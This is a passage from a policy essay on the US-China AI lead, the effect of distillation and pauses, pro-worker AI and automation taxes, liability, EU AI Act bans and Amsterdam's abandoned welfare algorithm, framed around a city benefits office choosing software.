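3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for the Chinese companies.
4. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, which is close to what Epoch observed.

ChinaTalk concludes that China is about 6 to 7 months behind the United States in AI, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American companies. The American lead may be larger, because Epoch dates models by their public release and American companies often hold back their best models for months. ChinaTalk would add about two months to account for this.

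We can use these figures to work out what a cap on American computing power might do. Sixteen is two doubled three times, so the American advantage amounts to four doublings, and each is worth about 3.25 months (13 ÷ 4). If American companies gave up half of their computing power, they would lose one doubling. What happens to their lead then depends on how much China gains by following:

| American computing power | Lead if China couldn't follow | Lead if following always recovers 6.5 months | Lead if following recovers half of the gap |
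|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times China's, as now | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

The last column seems more realistic, because a follower has less to copy the closer it gets, and can't overtake by copying alone. This supports ChinaTalk's view that limits on American companies would erase a sizable part of the lead but probably not all of it. The lead would also take time to shrink, since the companies would keep what they had already learned.

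ChinaTalk reasons that if American companies waited six more months to release new models, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. The American lead might then stay the same or even widen. That would reassure people who care mainly about the lead, but it would do little for those who want more time before capabilities become dangerous, because American companies would still be building as fast as before.

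The result depends on several assumptions. If Chinese companies got many more chips, through smuggling or their own production, the 13-month gap would shrink. If they stole a finished model, they could close most of it at once. Distillation may also be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. But resellers still offer access to Claude in China, and the defences hide the model's reasoning more than its actions, so a Chinese company can still train on the code Claude writes. ChinaTalk thinks China has copied most in agentic coding, which is also the skill most useful for building better AI.

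The largest uncertainty is whether past trends will hold. The 13-month figure comes from years when computing power mainly determined progress. If AI does most AI research, a lead of a few months could mean a far larger difference in capability than it does now. A Chinese company that reached that point while the Americans were observing a waiting period might pull ahead quickly. But it would still need enough chips to run its automated researchers, and the United States has its biggest advantage in chips.

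Even if ChinaTalk is right, the size of the lead limits how much time an American slowdown can gain without China's agreement. If American companies delayed a dangerous capability by a year, Chinese companies that could no longer copy them would reach it about 13 or 14 months after the Americans would have without the delay, so the Americans would still be ahead by a month or two. A two-year delay would put China first. Chinese companies might also need less than 13 months, because they could build on what they had already copied.

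The 60-to-90-day waiting period fits easily within these limits, if Lifland's estimate of a two-to-five-month delay is about right. Only the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for fits. Lifland, who wants many years, would therefore pause research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing, and try to slow China down too. Amodei would rather extend the lead with controls on chips and protection against distillation. He thinks a general pause by agreement is unlikely soon, because it would be so hard to verify that everyone had stopped.

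## Choosing what AI is built and used for

Slowing AI development doesn't determine what people use AI for. Suppose models improve at the same rate in two countries. Benefits offices in the first use each new model to replace clerks, while those in the second use it to help people apply. After ten years, both countries have equally capable AI, but people who lose their jobs get more help claiming benefits in the second.

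The city's benefits office could choose between three products, all built on the same general-purpose model:

| Product | What it does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces clerks | Decides claims and sends the letters | Fewer staff per claim |
| Helps clerks | Finds missing payslips and shows where records disagree | More correct decisions, especially in hard cases |
| Helps claimants | Checks an application before the claimant sends it, and finds people who are entitled to money but haven't claimed | Fewer eligible people without money |

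The third product might do the most good, but hardly anyone has a reason to pay for it. Unemployed people have little to spend, and every extra successful claim costs the ministry money. Vendors will therefore tend to build the first two.

### Who gains from new technology

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that technology has no fixed direction and usually follows the interests of those who can choose and pay for it. In the first decades of Britain's Industrial Revolution, factory owners grew rich while most workers' wages barely rose. Wages grew faster later in the nineteenth century, when railways and new industries needed new skills and workers were winning the vote and legal recognition for their unions. Historians dispute how slowly wages grew at first, among other details.

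In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) apply this argument to AI. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Automation, in which machines take over tasks people used to do, doesn't meet this definition. A robot that lays cable makes installation cheaper but an electrician's knowledge of cabling less valuable. Fibre optics and sensor-controlled lighting, by contrast, gave electricians new tasks, and also raised productivity because electricians could now provide something buildings hadn't had before. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had specialties that didn't exist in 1940.

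Most tools are harder to classify. An electric cable stripper lets an electrician do more work in a day, but she earns less if the price of installation falls faster than her output rises.

Acemoglu and colleagues think companies automate too much, partly to weaken their workers' bargaining position. Suppose a firm's specialists produce $10 million of value a year and are paid $4 million. With a new machine, less skilled staff could produce $9 million, and the staff and machine together would cost $2 million. The owners would then get $7 million instead of $6 million, although the firm would produce less. Developers also have reasons to favour automation. Their business customers want to cut costs, and many AI researchers see a machine that outdoes people at everything as their field's highest goal. But nobody has authoritative estimates of how AI investment is split between automation and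 other uses, and Acemoglu and colleagues base their claim that it leans towards automation on anecdotes.

The same technology can also serve opposite purposes. The assistant Empowerment Companion guides cleaners through their work and checks the results with a camera. Amazon's Flex app hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two differ little technically, and they can't predict whether employers will find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex. An office that buys a tool to help its clerks therefore has to keep checking how its managers use it.

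### How a tax can tip the choice

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5 percent, and the return on software and equipment at about 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after a 2017 reform.

Taxes can make it profitable to replace a worker with software that would otherwise cost more. A hypothetical insurer employs a clerk who takes home $30,000 a year. Tax makes up a quarter of the cost of employing her, which is $40,000. Software that does the same job costs $36,000 a year, of which only $300 is tax, because only the investors' return is taxed. The insurer therefore saves $4,000 a year by replacing her. Without any taxes, she would have cost $30,000 and the software $35,700, so the insurer would have kept her. It would also have kept her if tax had made up only a tenth of her cost, since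 she would then have cost about $33,300.

The tax changes the decision only because the two costs are close. If the software cost $10,000, the insurer would buy it under any of these taxes, and the saving would be real. A tax advantage therefore mostly adds automation that raises productivity only a little, which some economists call "so-so automation". By the 2020 paper's estimates, moving to the best possible taxes would raise employment by about 4 percent, but the gain in people's welfare would equal only a 0.38 percent increase in consumption.

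The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) calculates that a 2025 law has since cut the effective US tax rate on corporate investment in off-the-shelf software from 20.2 to 1.8 percent. A company's investment in training specific to its business is also taxed at 1.8 percent, so software now has a tax advantage over wages but not over such training.

The benefits office doesn't pay these taxes on its software, but they can still distort its accounts. If a clerk costs $40,000, about $10,000 of that returns to the state in taxes. Unless she soon finds another job, replacing her saves the state less than the office's budget shows.

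Some evidence of what happens when governments change such incentives comes from industrial robots rather than AI. In 2018 South Korea reduced a tax credit for automation for its larger firms. *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reported that the affected firms bought less automation and employed more people. A later version in *Essays on the real effects of Taxation* (2026) qualifies the employment result. Korean industries installed 28 percent fewer robots relative to the same industries in Japan, but the average effect on employment was indistinguishable from zero. Only firms that weren't short of money hired more. Sales and profits also improved at those firms, so the old credit may have been paying for robots that weren't worth buying.

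*Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that Japanese firms eligible for a tax credit bought more robots, and that firms employed more people one to three years after adopting them. Those firms may have taken business from competitors without robots, so total employment may not have risen. The studies suggest that taxes can change how much firms automate, but they don't justify promising that taxing automation will create jobs.

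### What other economists object

The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, doubts that anyone can tell which technologies are pro-worker. Expertise pays well partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads it lowers its price. Gans points out that schools did this to reading and writing, and that nobody calls universal education bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues call the effects of such tools ambiguous rather than bad, but Gans is right that this gives a government little guidance. One of their own examples, an AI tool that suggests lesson plans for small groups of pupils, might make teachers more valuable or might let people with less training do their job.

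Gans also asks what exactly the market gets wrong. With fossil fuels, economists could point to pollution that nobody paid for. In AI, the tax gap and the bargaining motive may be similar distortions. Other policies on the paper's list of nine, such as building AI expertise in government, may be sensible without correcting any distortion.

Governments may also choose badly. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that a technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of decisions by businesses and can't follow a plan made in Washington. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs. He still wants tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs, because he expects the gains from AI to cover the cost. Such measures give workers time, but they do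 little to change which products companies develop.

Automation also makes things cheaper. An opinion piece in The Korea Times (2025) argues that the savings become lower prices, higher wages and higher profits, and that people create other jobs by spending this money on other things. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* similarly objects that the case against self-checkout machines leaves out what the cashiers do next. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank, expects higher taxes on machinery to slow wage growth.

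This argument is strong on average but weaker for particular people. A 55-year-old clerk who knows benefits law very well may never earn as much again, even if her shopping gets cheaper. American output per person roughly doubled between 1980 and 2017, but the median real wage grew by only 16 percent. These figures show that workers can't count on getting much of the gain, though they don't prove that automation was bad for workers, because it is just one possible reason for the gap.

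The objections are stronger against steering a whole economy than against a government choosing what it buys. The benefits office has to choose anyway, and it only needs to find out whether one product helps its claimants, not classify every technology.

### Developing protective technologies first

The order in which technologies are developed also affects safety. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technology development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. If a dangerous technology is likely to come anyway, it helps to have the protection first. A research funder could fund monitoring sewage for new viruses before it funds work on making viruses more transmissible. Capability thresholds have a similar aim, but they hold a model back until its safeguards are ready, whereas a funder can speed up work on safeguards without delaying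 anyone.

The main difficulty is dual use, where the same technology can protect and harm. Sewage monitoring is an easy case because it is of little use to someone who wants to start an epidemic. An AI model that finds security holes is a much harder case, because it can find the same holes for a hospital's engineers and for a gang that wants to extort the hospital. The outcome then depends on who gets the model first and how fast they can act. Suppose the model finds 100 holes and the engineers can repair one a day. If they get the model 60 days before the gang does, 40 holes are still open when the gang starts looking, and the gang may need only one. The hospital might gain more from extra engineers than from a better model.

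Protective research can also speed up the AI development it is meant to guard against. Methods that make AI agents follow instructions more reliably reduce accidents, but they also make agents easier to sell and more useful to criminals. Almost every project has a conceivable harmful use, so instead of rejecting all of them, it makes more sense for funders to ask whether defenders or attackers would gain more. People will often disagree about the answer.

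The benefits office also has a small dual-use problem. A model that searches old files for people the office wrongly refused could, with little change, search for people it wrongly approved. The office can decide who may use the model and for what, but it can't solve the problem technically.

### Buying, funding and liability

Governments have the most influence where they are already the main customer. In the United States, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, government insurance programmes paid for 43 percent of the country's $4.9 trillion in health spending in 2023, and about 92 percent of spending on schools is public. A ministry that buys software for every benefits office could pay only if a trial showed that clerks made fewer mistakes with the product than without it. It could also offer a prize for the best result instead of specifying the product, leaving the design to people who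 know more about software.

Public money can change what institutions adopt. In 2009, Congress passed a law that used payments and penalties to get hospitals to keep electronic records. About 10 percent of American hospitals had them at the time, and within a decade nearly all did. But many doctors now complain about the hours they spend typing into these systems. The incentives got hospitals to buy the software, but it is harder to get software that helps the people who use it.

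Research funding has less influence over AI than it once had over other technologies. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. Industry hired nearly 70 percent of new American PhDs in AI in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Grants won't determine what frontier companies build, but they can pay for work that companies neglect. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest research on how to design AI that improves people's decisions instead of degrading them. That seems a good use of grants, given how often a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two would alone.

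Liability influences what companies build by making some harms expensive. The European Union's new product liability rules explicitly include software and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can get compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving carelessness. The rules cover injuries (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. They don't cover purely financial losses, so they give manufacturers a strong reason to prevent injuries but little reason to prevent wrongful refusals.

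The office could use its contract with the vendor to partly fill this gap. If the vendor owed €500 for each wrongful refusal caused by a software fault, 100 such refusals a month would cost it €50,000, which would give it a strong reason to deal with outdated addresses quickly. The vendor would probably also charge more, and argue in each case that the clerk should have noticed the error.

### Banning particular uses

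A ban on AI in general would be unworkable, but the EU has banned certain uses since February 2025. Article 5 of the AI Act forbids, among other things:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm,
- scoring people on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did,
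- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, and
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

From 2 December 2026, the EU also bans using AI to create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Companies that break Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

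The benefits office could still use an ordinary score based on income and work history. But it would be in serious trouble if it cut someone's benefits because of a score based on her social media posts. It also couldn't use cameras to detect whether its clerks were bored.

Such bans are clear about the uses they name, but similar uses can fall just outside them. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a call-centre company in Colombia whose software watches employees at home and sends managers a screenshot if someone eats at her desk or looks at her phone. In Europe this wouldn't break the ban on inferring emotions, because the software detects behaviour rather than emotions, though privacy or labour law might stop it. Article 5 also forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime "based solely" on profiling or personality traits. The word "solely" creates the same problem as in the GDPR, since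 a police force might avoid the ban by adding a human assessment that changes nothing.

### Amsterdam's withdrawal

A public body can also decide against a system it has already built. From 2021 Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications needed a closer look. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, it was trained on past cases, used 15 pieces of data, and passed the applications it flagged to an employee. A report published by the Pulitzer Center describes its purpose as avoiding a repeat of earlier Dutch scandals in which biased algorithms had harmed innocent people, rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

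The city took more care than most. It tested the model for bias and revised it when it found some. It also consulted a council representing the people most affected, which raised concerns about bias and personal data and identified variables that could lead to discrimination. The developers made changes, and the city tried the model on real applications in 2023 but abandoned the project afterwards.

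Accounts differ on why Amsterdam scrapped the model. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that the city did so because some biases, including one against women, remained in the live pilot. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the results as positive on the chosen measures and attributes the decision to the elected city council, which shared the concerns of the people consulted. Both accounts may be right, because a model can meet its overall targets and still treat women worse than men.

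Women may still be treated unfairly now that the city has abandoned the model, because caseworkers choosing files themselves may be biased too. The consultant who managed the pilot had hoped that the model would remove bias from the process. The city can find out only by testing its caseworkers as strictly as it tested the model. Still, refusing the system was a legitimate choice, because elected officials made it with evidence from a real trial and before the city depended on the software. One critic quoted in the Pulitzer Center's coverage saw "unfixable" problems in using the model on real people. The council didn't have to agree with him to conclude that the benefits weren't worth the risk.

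### What the benefits office should settle before buying

The director should first write down what the system is for. "Efficiency" is too vague, since carelessly refusing sixty people a day is also efficient. A better purpose would be to pay eligible people sooner and wrongly refuse fewer of them. She should also list what the system is not for, such as investigating fraud or ranking clerks by speed, and require the city council's approval for any new use. If a software update later added a risk score, someone would have to get the council's approval before clerks sorted their queue by it.

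She also needs a contract that lets the office leave. Besides access to the logs and notice of changes to the model, it could include these terms:

- The contract ends after a year unless the council votes to renew it, so that doing nothing ends the system instead of extending it.
- The vendor can't raise the price at renewal by more than a fixed percentage.
- The office can export its records in a format that other software can read, and it tries this once before the system goes live.
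- The vendor keeps the system running for three months after notice while the office moves its work elsewhere.
- The vendor can't use the clerks' decisions to train products for other customers without a separate agreement. Otherwise the clerks would be teaching software to replace them.

These terms cost money, and a small city may lack the bargaining power to get them all. A ministry that negotiated for every office would have a better chance.

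Finally, the office should decide in advance what result would end the project, because people who have spent a year on a system will find reasons to continue. It could commit to stopping if eligible people were refused as often as before, or if the system wrongly flagged women clearly more often than men. The second test needs a lot of cases. Suppose the system wrongly flags 3 percent of eligible men and 4 percent of eligible women. In a pilot with 1,000 of each, it would flag 30 men and 40 women, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 of each, it would flag 150 men and 200 women, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. A small pilot that finds no bias could therefore have missed a modest difference between men and women.

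The trial should also compare the system with other ways to spend the money. If the software costs as much as two clerks, the office should find out what two more clerks would achieve.
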